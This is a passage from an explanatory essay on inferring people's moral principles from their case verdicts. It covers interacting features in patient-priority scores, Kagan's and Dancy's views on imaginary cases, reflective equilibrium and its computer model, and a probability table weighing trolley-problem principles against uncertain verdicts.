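The score is 28 both for a patient who has waited four years and would gain 20 years of life, and for one who hasn't waited and would gain 28. Four years of waiting therefore make up for eight life-years, or two life-years for each year waited. But if the patient who has waited four years would gain only five, the score is 7, and the same wait makes up for only two life-years. A program that learned the first rate would give this patient 5 + 8 = 13 points and predict that the person will choose them over a patient who would gain ten years and hasn't waited. The person's own scores for the two patients are 7 and 10, so they will choose the one who hasn't waited.

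Kagan's argument still allows a case to rule out a principle. "Killing is always worse than letting die" implies that Smith acted worse than Jones, so the verdict that they acted equally badly contradicts it. But that verdict can't show that the difference between killing and letting die never matters. To find out where it matters, the questioner has to repeat the comparison in several settings, for example with patients who would gain five, 20 and 40 years, and include principles that let features interact.

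Jonathan Dancy goes further in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, where he calls it "hopeless" to extract principles from an imaginary case and apply them to a real one. He asks whether two cases must get the same verdict if they share every feature relevant to the verdict on one of them but differ in other ways. According to *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Dancy thinks that cases can instead give us "reminders" of what might matter. If he is right, every list of general principles is misspecified. A questioner who wants to describe a person's moral views can test how serious this problem is by checking whether a principle chosen with invented cases predicts that person's verdicts on real ones.

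### Giving up the verdict instead of the principle

When a program eliminates principles, it rejects any that conflict with a verdict. Many philosophers prefer reflective equilibrium, in which a person can revise either the principle or the verdict. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe how a person starts with some views, looks for a few principles that systematise them, and then adjusts both until they fit together. The starting views needn't all be about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality". A firm belief that one must not use people can therefore count against an uncertain verdict on the loop case.

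Kauppinen accepts that the loop case counts against double effect, but even competent verdicts are fallible, he says, so the balance of reasons might still favour keeping the principle. Kamm suggests a way to keep both the verdict and the principle. Turning the trolley stops it from hitting the five from the front, and the lone man's body is needed only because the trolley would otherwise come round and hit them from behind. So perhaps turning it doesn't treat him merely as a means. If so, the questioner was wrong about what the principle implies.

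Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. It represents a topic as a set of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. In their examples, the model scores each combination of theory and commitments with

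Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the current commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is high when the person keeps most of their initial commitments. The program picks the theory that scores best given the current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes.

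In one example, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. A person starts out accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5. No principle can fit all of these, because sentence 2 contradicts sentence 4, so a version space would be empty. In the model, the person instead adopts sentence 1 as a principle, since it explains three of the four commitments, and drops sentence 2.

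Revising commitments doesn't always settle which principle to accept. In another example, where the person starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, theories based on sentence 1 and on sentence 2 do equally well, and the program reaches one or the other depending on its random choices. The program also doesn't always find the best score. It did so in 95% of 500 runs with random starting commitments and in 88% of 500 runs with random weights in the formula. The results depend heavily on the weights. If faithfulness counts for more, the person will keep more of their initial views, and Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance.

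Their model treats all commitments as equally firm, although they say that adding weights would be straightforward. A program that tracks probabilities can do something similar by using a person's confidence in each verdict. Suppose a person is 90% sure that one may turn the trolley in the switch case, 95% sure that one may not push the man in the footbridge case, and less sure that one may turn the trolley in the loop case. The program multiplies each principle's starting probability by the person's confidence in every verdict the principle matches and by their doubt about every verdict it contradicts. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Thomson's principle about redirecting threats starts with half the probability of each of the others because it is more complicated.

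| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Start | If 60% sure about loop | If 80% sure about loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | May | May | May | 29% | 4% | 6% |
| Never kill | May not | May not | May not | 29% | 6% | 3% |
| Double effect | May | May not | May not | 29% | 52% | 30% |
| Redirecting threats | May | May not | May | 14% | 39% | 60% |

In a strict version space, only Thomson's principle would survive, however unsure the person was about the loop. With weighted verdicts, double effect ranks higher until the person is two-thirds sure that one may turn the trolley. Below that level, it makes more sense to give up the verdict than to accept a more complicated principle.

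This calculation resembles the one for slips, but it doesn't involve asking the person to reconsider. Suppose the program does ask, and someone who was 60% sure that one may turn the trolley becomes 60% sure that one may not after learning that double effect forbids it. If the program replaces the old verdict with the new one, the probability of double effect rises from 52% to 68%. But the person changed their answer only because they already found double effect convincing, so the program shouldn't treat the new verdict as independent evidence for it.

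When a person changes a verdict, the program should ask why. If they had overlooked something in the story, such as the track looping back, the new verdict can replace the old one. If they changed it only to fit the principle, the program should keep the old verdict as evidence and store the new one separately. A hospital that wants to describe its patients' views will then have to choose between their first reactions and the views they hold after thinking about principles.
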